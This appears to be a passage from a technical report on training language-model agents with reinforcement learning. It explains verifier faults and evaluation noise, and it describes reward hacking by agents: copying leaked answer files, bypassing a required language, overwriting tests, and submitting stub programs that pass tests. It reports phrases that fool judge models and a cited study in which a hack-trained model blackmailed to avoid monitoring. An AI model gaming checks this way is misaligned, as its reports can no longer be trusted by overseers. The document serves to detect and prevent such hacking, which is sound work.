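To encourage an agent to use its tools, a developer might give it 1 point for solving a task plus 0.1 for each tool call, up to 20 calls. An agent that solves the task in five calls would then earn 1.5 points, while one that makes 20 pointless calls and solves nothing would earn 2.

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two solve the task in five calls and earn 1.5 points each, two make 20 pointless calls and earn 2 points each, and four give up after five calls and earn 0.5 points each. The mean reward is 1.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.65. The advantage is +0.58 for each rollout that solves the task, +1.35 for each that makes pointless calls, and −0.96 for each that gives up. The update therefore reinforces the pointless calls more than twice as strongly as the solutions.

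Cutting the bonus to 0.01 per call lets successful attempts outscore failed ones again, but only on tasks the model sometimes solves. If every attempt fails, the rollouts' rewards differ only in the bonus. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales even a tiny bonus up to a full-sized advantage, so the model still learns to make pointless calls. Giving the bonus only for solved tasks avoids this, though it still encourages the agent to add unnecessary calls to its solutions.

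### Weak tests, leaked answers and flattered judges

Verifiers sometimes reward a wrong solution (a false positive) or give a correct one no reward (a false negative). In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of mistake when they read rollouts from the original Tmax tasks.

| Fault | Task | What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
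| Weak test | Repair a C++ program that finds the fastest network path, using no other language | Its C++ program kept timing out, so it got the answer with Python | 1 |
| Leaked answer | Read a news ticker from a video | Copied the text from an answer file in the sandbox | 1 |
| Broken reference program | Write a replacement for a tool that compares version numbers | Noticed that the original always reported success, and wrote a script that did the same | 1 |
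| Wrong expected value | Calculate a probability from a given formula | Correctly got 0.664799, but the verifier had 0.664815 | 0 |
| Test of the wrong thing | Repair a text-processing program | Produced exactly the right output, but the verifier also searched the code for a particular function name | 0 |

The agent with the video first tried to do the task properly. It extracted frames and ran text recognition on them, but its result had a similarity of only 0.37 to the true text, and the verifier required 0.85. It had already come across the answer file while looking around, so it used that instead. A reward of 1 for this rollout makes the model more likely to look for answer files next time.

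Language models that act as judges have a different weakness, because certain phrases can make them accept any answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase got wrong answers accepted 80.6% of the time by a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, and 14.6% of the time by GPT-4o. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this flaw, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

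Fine-tuning that second judge on the strings that had fooled it prevented the collapses. Another search then found new strings that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A developer can reject empty answers with one line of code, but can't list every phrase that might fool the judge.

The worst case is a verifier that the agent can edit. If the tests are in the agent's sandbox, it can overwrite them instead of passing them. In one such experiment in the survey, a small Phi model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its rollouts and could solve only 1.2% of the test problems.

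### How common are these faults in experts' environments?

Ivison and colleagues had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, audit the 14,601 tasks they first generated for Tmax. It flagged 76.4% for verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for having the answer somewhere in the environment. Only 7.7% had no flagged faults. The same model then repaired most of the faulty tasks, and the researchers dropped the rest.

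They trained the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on the tasks both before and after these repairs:

| Training data | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| Tasks before repair | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| Tasks after repair | 65.6% | 29.6% |

The repairs seem to have helped on the Lite benchmark, but the 2.3-point difference on version 2.1 is within the margin of error. More surprisingly, tasks that were mostly faulty produced about two thirds of the total gain on one benchmark and three quarters on the other. A model can still learn from a weak test if it usually passes by doing the task.

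The idea of auditing the tasks came from Yao and colleagues, whose recipe, River, appeared in August 2026. They had GPT-5.4 audit the unrepaired Tmax collection, then removed the tasks it found faulty or couldn't solve in two attempts. This left about 3,500 tasks, fewer than 30% of the original collection. Averaged over four model sizes from two to 27 billion parameters, models trained on these tasks gained about twice as much on Terminal-Bench Lite as the original Tmax models had, and 30% more on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

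The filter also removed the hardest tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better verifiers. A test with Qwen3-8B suggests a smaller effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model averaged 12.5% on four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on 3,500 randomly chosen Tmax tasks raised this to 17.7%, and the full River recipe raised it to 19.4%. The recipe also includes a penalty for repetition, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. For a small team, the more useful finding may be that a quarter of the tasks was enough, because a smaller set is easier to check.

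Estimates of how many tasks are flawed differ widely between AI auditors. GPT-5.4 found no fault in 35.8% of the Tmax tasks, nearly five times the share that GPT 5.6 Sol passed in largely the same set. GPT-5.4 passed only 10.1% and 3.3% of the tasks in two other public collections.

An audit like this finds tasks that look exploitable, while Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, looked for tasks that agents could actually exploit. They took 1,860 tasks from five public sets, including Terminal-Bench, and told three leading models to find ways of passing without doing the work as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second round to confirm the results, they had found 331 exploitable tasks, or 18% of the total. The rate varied from 13% to 24% between sets.

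More than half of the 3,632 successful hacks were programs that passed every test but contained no real logic. In others, the agent made up the expected output, read the answers from the verifier's code or replaced a system program that the verifier relied on. These agents had been told to cheat, and would presumably have done so less often otherwise. But reinforcement learning makes far more attempts at each task and reinforces any behaviour that earns a reward, so a developer can't assume that a loophole will stay unused.

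### Should the reward depend only on the outcome?

Rewarding only the final result gives the model fewer things to exploit. Ivison and colleagues used outcome-only rewards for Tmax, and Austin settled on them for Orca-Agent after every more complex reward led to collapse.

Even partial credit for passing tests can backfire. Yao and colleagues tried a reward that depended half on the share of tests passed and half on passing them all. An agent that passed six of ten tests and stopped would earn 0.3, with no risk of wasting effort on the rest. The training reward and the score on held-back tasks of the same kind both rose, but performance on outside benchmarks fell. Rollouts became shorter because the agent was learning to satisfy a few tests and declare the task finished.

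The same reward did no such harm when the model started with broader skills. In the failed run, supervised fine-tuning had covered mostly simple file commands. When Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment after fine-tuning on a wider range of work, benchmark scores improved with both partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards. They think a model that can finish the tasks has less need for shortcuts. Partial credit is therefore most likely to do damage when a beginner's model rarely succeeds, which is also when it is most tempting to use.

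Some intermediate rewards help. River subtracts a small amount from the advantage of any turn in which the agent repeats an earlier command and gets much the same output. This penalty reduced repetition and improved the benchmark scores. Yao and colleagues also tried a bonus for checking the work before finishing, because successful rollouts did this more often. The model checked its work more, but its scores didn't improve. Models may just be more likely to check their work when the task is already going well.

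These results suggest that penalising a specific waste of effort is safer than rewarding signs of good work. The agent in the tool-bonus example could earn points by making more calls, but a repetition penalty gives a model no points to earn. In the Stanford project that rewarded each reasoning step, models likewise kept adding steps and never reached an answer.

Intermediate rewards are most valuable when every attempt at a task fails, because an outcome-only reward then gives the model nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues' largest model produced its best travel plans when it earned points for partial progress, but this also weakened its question answering. Gupta and Joshi describe a more cautious design, which uses a model to score individual reasoning steps only if the whole group of attempts has failed. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred in runs where the same kind of model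 supplied the reward throughout. In one of those runs, accuracy on school-level maths fell from 71% to 31%.

### How much verifier error can training tolerate?

Training can survive a lot of random error. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, without regard to what they contain. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, so being right is still worth 0.7. In general,

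average advantage of being right = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning slows in proportion to the fall in this number, stops at zero and reverses below zero. Experiments on code generation broadly matched this, though false positives did more harm than predicted. With the number at 0.3, a model scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

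Other results in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that tolerance for wrong rewards varies widely. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored 72% on a maths test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rollouts lowered them by three to five.

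However, most faults in a homemade verifier depend on some feature of the answer rather than occurring at random, and the model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained one small model from the Qwen family and one from the OLMo family.

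| Fault added to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse |

The models got around the false negatives by changing the format of their answers. The false positives were more harmful. By about step 50, the verifier that accepted near misses was rewarding almost every wrong answer, which left few groups with mixed rewards to learn from.

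The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, but one that mentioned Python tended to write a short program and then invent its output, since it had no way to run the code. Training reinforced that whole habit, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was correct.

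A fault could ruin a run even if the model rarely triggered it at first. The outcome depended on how often the model produced the trigger by chance and how much doing so raised its reward. When the keyword earned a reward only half the time, the model never learned to exploit it.

Faults that the model doesn't find may do very little harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky tests on simple programming problems raised the training reward by eight points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. This probably helps explain why the unrepaired Tmax tasks worked as well as they did.

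Nearly all of this evidence comes from single answers to maths and coding problems. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents, though the before-and-after comparison by Ivison and colleagues comes close. An agent can explore its sandbox, read files and change programs, so it has many more ways to trigger a verifier error than a model that only writes an answer. It would be unwise to assume that agents can tolerate as much error.

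### Four checks a beginner can run

A second language model can audit the tasks before training begins. It reads the instructions, the verifier and the files that define the environment, and looks for ways to pass without doing the work or to fail after doing it correctly. This takes little compute because the tasks don't have to be run. Its main weakness is that a clean verdict is unreliable. Yao and colleagues gave 120 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 without showing it GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but on only six of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean. A beginner can therefore use an audit to reject tasks, but can't rely on it to show that the remaining ones are sound.

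Asking the auditor to repair the tests is riskier than discarding the task. In one experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, language models wrote repaired tests, and 62% of them rejected a known correct solution. Running a correct solution through each repaired test would catch this.

A developer can test what the verifier enforces by submitting deliberately wrong solutions, such as an empty answer, made-up numbers in the right format, a program that prints fixed outputs, or a correct result obtained by a forbidden method. Correct solutions in several styles are just as useful, because they expose false negatives. These tests only cover the cheats the developer can think of. A strong model told to cheat, as in *Terminal Wrench*, will find more, but it needs several tries. In a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker got a known wrong solution accepted on 18.4% of tasks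 at the first attempt and on 28.5% after repeated attempts.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately plants loopholes, such as a hidden solution file, and records whether an agent uses them. This reliably measures a model's tendency to cheat, but it detects only cheating that uses the planted loopholes.

Once training has begun, it helps to keep a second, stricter set of tests hidden outside the sandbox and record the score without using it as a reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems built this way, with one secure verifier alongside many exploitable ones. If the reward keeps rising while the hidden score doesn't, the model has probably found a loophole. The developer has to compare the two scores throughout the run, because in one experiment on logic puzzles they diverged only after about 250 steps. Hidden tests also fail if they miss the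 same problems as the visible ones. More tests of the final answer would not have caught the agent that used Python instead of C++, because its answer was correct.

Reading transcripts can reveal loopholes that nobody anticipated, which the other checks mostly miss. The successful rollouts deserve the most attention, especially unusually short ones. But there are too many transcripts to read them all, and a sample can miss a rare hack. If 2% of rollouts contain a certain hack, a random sample of 50 transcripts has only a 64% chance of including it. A sample is more likely to catch the hack once it becomes more common, but by then training has already reinforced it.

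A judge model can read far more transcripts than a person. In tests by Bercovich and colleagues, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest rollouts, the judge caught 82% of hacks when it could see the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the commands and their results. Hacks that looked like a simple method or a generous reading of the instructions became especially hard to spot once the reasoning no longer mentioned cheating.

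Transcripts from a teacher model need the same scrutiny if the developer uses them for supervised fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that hacks in as little as 1% of the examples could teach a model to cheat, and the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, this happened with two of the six models tested, both from the Qwen family. Removing the transcripts that passed the tests without solving the problem prevented it.

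### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on some tasks often cheats on similar ones. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b in exploitable coding environments. They then gave it new programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its rate of cheating on these problems rose from 3% to 38%, but it rose only slightly on two other sets of tasks. Training the model beforehand on written principles, including never gaming an evaluation, did not prevent it from learning to cheat on coding tasks.

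How far cheating generalizes to new exploits also depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on one group of exploits and tested them on others. The gpt-oss models cheated more whether or not the prompt asked them to, while the Qwen models cheated more only when asked.

There is also evidence that learning to cheat on one task can worsen a model's behaviour elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt described the available hacks, and within 24 steps the model was using them almost every time. It then behaved worse in situations unrelated to coding, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitored it, and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. This change did not appear in runs where the model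 never learned to cheat.

These conditions were extreme, since the model knew the hacks in advance and honest work could not pass the tests. Other open-weight models, which discovered hacks themselves in a wide variety of coding tasks, often cheated but showed almost no misconduct of this broader kind. An amateur with a few exploitable tests is therefore much more likely to get an agent that fakes its coding results than one that blackmails people.

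Jose and Stastny found that they could prevent the wider effect either by fixing the tests or by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case. Telling the model this seems to stop it from treating the cheating as a sign of bad character, but the model still learned to cheat, so this method does not help someone who wants an agent that does the work.

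## How often are the reported gains not real?

Nobody has counted how often hobby projects report gains that aren't real, but retests of published work suggest that it is common. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested nine small models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same DeepSeek model. Only one showed a clear improvement across a range of maths tests. Two of the nine were trained mainly to give shorter answers, but the rest were trained to be more accurate.

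Reported gains can be misleading even when the verifier has no loophole. A developer can mistake chance variation for learning if the test is too small, or credit training for an improvement that a better prompt would also have produced.

### Thirty problems are too few

Many small projects test their models on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. If a model solves a share *p* of *N* problems, the standard error of its score is

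standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

For a model with 40% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089, or about nine percentage points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so this model could solve anywhere from 7 to 17 of the 30 problems.

A measured gain contains the errors of two scores. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is √2 times that of a single score, or nearly 13 points. The next table shows how large a gain must be to pass the usual 5% significance test when both models solve about 40% of the problems. The last column assumes that the developer compares the models problem by problem. It uses a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) that the standard error of such a comparison is about the same as that of a single score.

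| Problems | Standard error of one score | Gain needed, separate scores | Gain needed, paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.9 points | 25 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 4.9 | 14 | 10 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6 | 4 |

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo) reported that $42 of training raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 28.8% to 46.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so that gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, the trained model scored 29.7% and the starting model 28.7%.

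Some hobby results are large enough that they are unlikely to be chance. On 68 questions, a rise from 23% to 53%, like the one diegocaples reported for the document-search agent, would be almost four standard errors. Other projects have used even smaller tests than AIME. *TLA-Prover* (2026) describes an early test with six problems and a standard error of about 20 points. The project replaced that test with a set of 30 problems.

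### What repeated runs and paired comparisons can fix

Wang separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Data noise arises because another equally good set of problems might have suited the model better or worse. Repeating the test reduces only prediction noise.

The DeepSeek starting model's AIME 2024 score, for example, had prediction noise of 4.8 points, measured as the standard deviation between runs. The formula above gives a total standard error of 8.3 points, which leaves √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points, of data noise. Averaging ten runs cuts the prediction noise to 1.5 points but the total only to 6.9, so a precise score on those 30 problems is still a rough measure of performance on competition maths in general.

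A paired comparison removes much of the data noise because both models face the same problems. Suppose a starting model solves 30 of 100 tasks and the trained model solves 40. If the trained model gained 14 tasks and lost four, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it gained 30 and lost 20, the scores would be the same, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test, and it ignores the tasks on which the models agree. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked a formula for how many problems such a test needs. On real benchmark data, tests of the recommended size detected differences of six to ten points about 80% of the time, which was the target rate.

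Averaging repeated runs and pairing work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a gain has to reach 11 points to be significant when a developer compares two separate scores. Either method alone lowers this threshold to eight points, and using both lowers it to between two and four.

Comparing results task by task also shows whether one task produced the whole lead. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

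Neither remedy helps if the test measures the wrong thing. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six combinations of agent and model. Only ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data to use, but those ten included the seven highest scores. When the researchers tested the programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement remained.

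### Lucky checkpoints and lucky seeds

Training produces many saved versions of a model, and choosing the one with the best test score makes noise look like a gain. If a developer tests ten equally good versions once each, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Given the DeepSeek model's standard deviation on AIME 2024, that is an apparent gain of seven points.

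Dang and Ngo reported results for versions saved at step 50 or 100, before their runs got worse. They had plotted scores on two of their five benchmarks throughout training, so those scores probably influenced which versions they chose. One of the two benchmarks was AMC 2023, another competition, with 40 problems. They reported a rise from 62.9% to 80.0% on it for their second model, Open-RS2. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 71.5% for the starting model and 73.0% for Open-RS2. About half of the reported 17-point gain therefore came from Dang and Ngo's lower starting score, and most of the rest came from their higher final score.

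The random seed used in training also matters, since it determines details such as the order of the tasks. The size of its effect varies widely between projects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a range of 7.7 points between seeds when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA, a larger effect than that of any change to the data or recipe the project tested. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs that taught a model to find items on a computer screen differed by less than a point, possibly because all three started from the same well-prepared checkpoint.

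A developer who only wants a working agent can manage with one seed, because a good test of the finished model shows whether it improved. The developer needs a second seed to claim that a reward or algorithm caused the improvement, or that others can expect the same result.

### Random rewards and understated baselines

The problem became widely known in June 2025 with *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points, and rewarding correct formatting alone added 13.8. These spurious rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models. A developer using Qwen could therefore see a large gain from a broken reward and conclude that the reward worked.

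Chandak, Goel and Prabhu soon questioned the size of these gains by comparing the starting scores reported in seven prominent papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had reported starting scores so far below those results that the effect of training was unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model's official or standardised result.

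Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from about 49% to about 70%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model at 64.3% without that training, which would reduce the gain to roughly six points. The true gain could be larger, because better test settings might have raised the trained model's score too. Finding out would require testing the model in the same way before and after training.

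Chandak and colleagues list fixes that take almost no effort: using the right prompt format, extracting the final answer more reliably, using the recommended sampling settings, allowing enough length for the model to finish its answer, and including a few worked examples in the prompt. If these changes raise scores as much as training does, the training has mostly taught the model to handle the way it is tested.

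Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on the smallest benchmarks varied by up to 15 points across 20 runs that differed only in the random seed used for testing. Moving the same model between five computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to eight points. They then retested published models under standard conditions, with ten runs on each AIME set and three on MATH-500.

| Starting model → trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
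|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B → Open-RS3 | 28.7% → 29.7% | 22.3% → 24.7% | 84.9% → 84.2% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B → DeepScaleR | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% | 84.9% → 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Oat-Zero | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% | 64.3% → 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% | 64.6% → 83.9% |

Oat-Zero's published score of 43.3% on AIME 2024 came from a single attempt at each problem. Its improvement on the 2024 problems also did not carry over to the 2025 problems, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting.

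### Why Qwen improved and Llama didn't

One explanation is contamination, which means that a benchmark's problems were in the text a model learned from, so the model may remember answers instead of working them out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced any. The newer Qwen3 models, which many amateurs use, showed similar signs of memorisation on the older benchmarks.

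Wu, Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training on new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it. They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from formatting. The untrained Qwen model scored much higher without the official chat template than with it, and training with the template largely brought the score back up to that higher level.

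GRPO's clipping rule could explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers. Random rewards should push a token's probability up as much as down, but the rule blocks any push that would take the probability further past a limit, typically 20% above or below its old value. It still allows pushes back towards the old value. A token at 50% has limits at 40% and 60%, so the effects roughly balance. A token at 85% would have an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so the rule blocks only downward pushes. Tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same drift in a toy problem with two equally good choices. GRPO moved towards the choice the model had preferred at the start, while a simpler algorithm didn't.

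Training with random rewards strengthens whatever habits a model already has. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen often reasoned by writing code it couldn't run, and that random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. Qwen's answers were more often correct when it did this. A model without a helpful habit gains nothing from having its existing habits strengthened.

Later work suggests that contamination doesn't explain everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. It compares two versions of an OLMo model, from just before and just after the start of mid-training, a late stage that uses selected, task-focused text. Both versions trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the rollouts came from the later version, the earlier version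 gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. What a model learned before reinforcement learning therefore affects how much it gains from random rewards, even when it can't have memorised the answers.

The same experiments show how misleading a single run can be. The later model gained only 4.5 points on average with rollouts from the earlier version, but one run took it from 13.5% to 80%.

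Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. They also report evidence that the clipping effect is too small to be the main cause. As was warned in 2025, a higher score for a Qwen model on an old maths benchmark is still poor evidence that a reward works. But the claim that random rewards help only on memorised problems no longer holds.

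### Agents and their harnesses

Agent tests also add noise, because a small difference in an early step can change the rest of the attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, running 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each. Even with 500 tasks per run, the best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one case, two attempts were identical for 93 tokens, until the model wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in the attempt that failed and "check" the source in the one that succeeded.

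At the typical level of variation, detecting a five-point improvement on these tasks takes two runs of each agent, a two-point improvement takes about nine, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Amateurs should therefore look for large gains and ignore small ones.

Test settings can even make a trained model look worse than the model it started from. DeepSWE is a version of Qwen3-32B that another team trained by reinforcement learning to fix software. In the harness used for its training, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 23.9%, each at its recommended temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. With the temperature at zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, DeepSWE solved 19.2% and Qwen3-32B solved 22.3%.

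The harness can matter more than training. Another coding model, Devstral 2, solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Lewis in which better context handling raised the number of tasks the same model solved from 43 to 72 out of the same 169. Austin's untrained agent reached the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in the same way.

The machines running the tests can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources. Scores may also differ between versions of a benchmark. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, that release fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including some whose time or memory limits were too tight for valid solutions. Measuring a gain therefore requires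 testing the starting model again rather than copying its score from an old leaderboard.

### Gains that hold up

Some gains hold up under strict testing. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero improved across several benchmarks in the 2025 retests, though neither was a hobby project. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates that training the Open Reasoner Zero models cost from $1,200 to $103,000. Researchers who hadn't trained DeepSWE measured its ten-point lead at the recommended settings, and they ran each test ten times.

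Tmax also does well. Its nine-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is only about two standard errors by Wang's rule, because the benchmark has just 89 tasks, but its equally large gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified is about four standard errors.

Smaller experiments can be convincing too. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model went from 21% to 47% on school-level maths with one training seed and from 23% to 50% with another. The share of correctly formatted answers fell slightly in both runs, so better formatting can't explain the improvement. Even a gain of about two points can be credible. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a modified version of GRPO beat the original by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with three matched seeds, and each score was averaged over six benchmarks and 32 attempts per problem.

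A gain can also be useful without giving the model a new ability. An agent that stops garbling its search requests is a better agent, even if it could already search. If a better prompt would have achieved the same gain, the developer has wasted money on training. That is a bigger problem for a regulator than for the developer, because anyone could then get the same agent from the released model without training it.

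### A test an amateur can afford

A small team could use this procedure for most agent projects:

1. Before training, set aside about 200 test tasks and another 50 for choosing settings and saved versions. Remove anything that overlaps with the training tasks, and write or generate new tasks where possible, since the model may have seen public ones.
2. Give the starting model a fair chance. Try its official chat template, recommended temperature, a generous token limit and a few worked examples, using only the 50 tasks. Read some failures to see whether the model was wrong or the program misread its answer.
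3. Fix the harness, sandbox provider, time limits and verifier. Run the starting model and the chosen trained version three times each on the 200 tasks.
4. For each task, subtract the starting model's success rate from the trained model's. The average of these differences is the gain, and their standard deviation divided by √200 is its standard error. A gain of less than two standard errors is inconclusive.
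5. Check unusually good results for cheating, and test both models on one outside benchmark or in a second harness.
6. Repeat the training with another seed before recommending the method to anyone else, and report every run, including the failures.

The 1,200 rollouts in step 3 would cost about $34 for the ten-turn agent priced earlier, using Qwen3.5-9B on Tinker and five-minute sandboxes. A second training run would add about $280. Someone who can't afford the second run can still show that one model improved, which is all many projects need.

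## Can AI coding assistants supply the missing expertise?

AI coding assistants can now do most of the programming for a small training run and can often work out why a run has failed. They are less reliable at deciding what to reward and judging whether the training worked. Novices are weak in these areas too, so an assistant only partly makes up for their inexperience.

An AI coding assistant could train a model alone, save time for an expert who checks its work, or enable a novice to do what previously took an expert. Nearly all the evidence is about assistants working alone, so it is an imperfect guide to what a novice could do with an assistant. A novice can correct an assistant that has stopped working toward the goal, but may also accept a result that an expert would reject.

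### Assistants working alone

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave AI coding assistants ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a small base model's score on a benchmark. The assistants could search the internet but had no starter code, training data, suggested settings or human help. The tests covered 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. The rules banned training on the test questions, changing the evaluation code and submitting a different model. A language model checked for violations, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

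In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short Python programs. It found a dataset, wrote a training script using LoRA and filtered out examples that resembled the test. It then started a job that would have taken almost 15 hours, but the job timed out after nearly six, when it was 38% complete. The assistant cut the dataset to a tenth of its size, finished a run, tracked down a missing configuration file and trained again with more examples. Gemma's score rose from zero on a first sample of 20 problems to 37.3% on 150. The work cost $4.62 in fees for the assistant, plus up to about $30 for the GPU. A competent engineer might have taken longer to write the code, but would probably have noticed sooner that the first job was too slow.

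The next table gives average scores for the four base models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best assistant in the March results. The last column shows scores for the official versions, which the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
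| School-level maths (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

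Opus 4.6 tripled the average score, but much of that gain did not need training. Its entire lead over untrained models given worked examples came from the tool-calling benchmark, and those models did slightly better on the other six combined. The science result is also less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score 25% and the untrained models scored far below that, often by giving answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expect an assistant to reach about 30% overall just by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. To score higher, it would probably need a stronger model as a teacher, reinforcement learning or a new method.

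The average may understate how much an assistant could help an amateur, who usually wants a model with one skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calls, compared with 67% for Google's official version, which had to be good at many other things. Amateurs can also give an assistant a working script from a public guide, which the benchmark did not allow.

### Later scores, and what they measure

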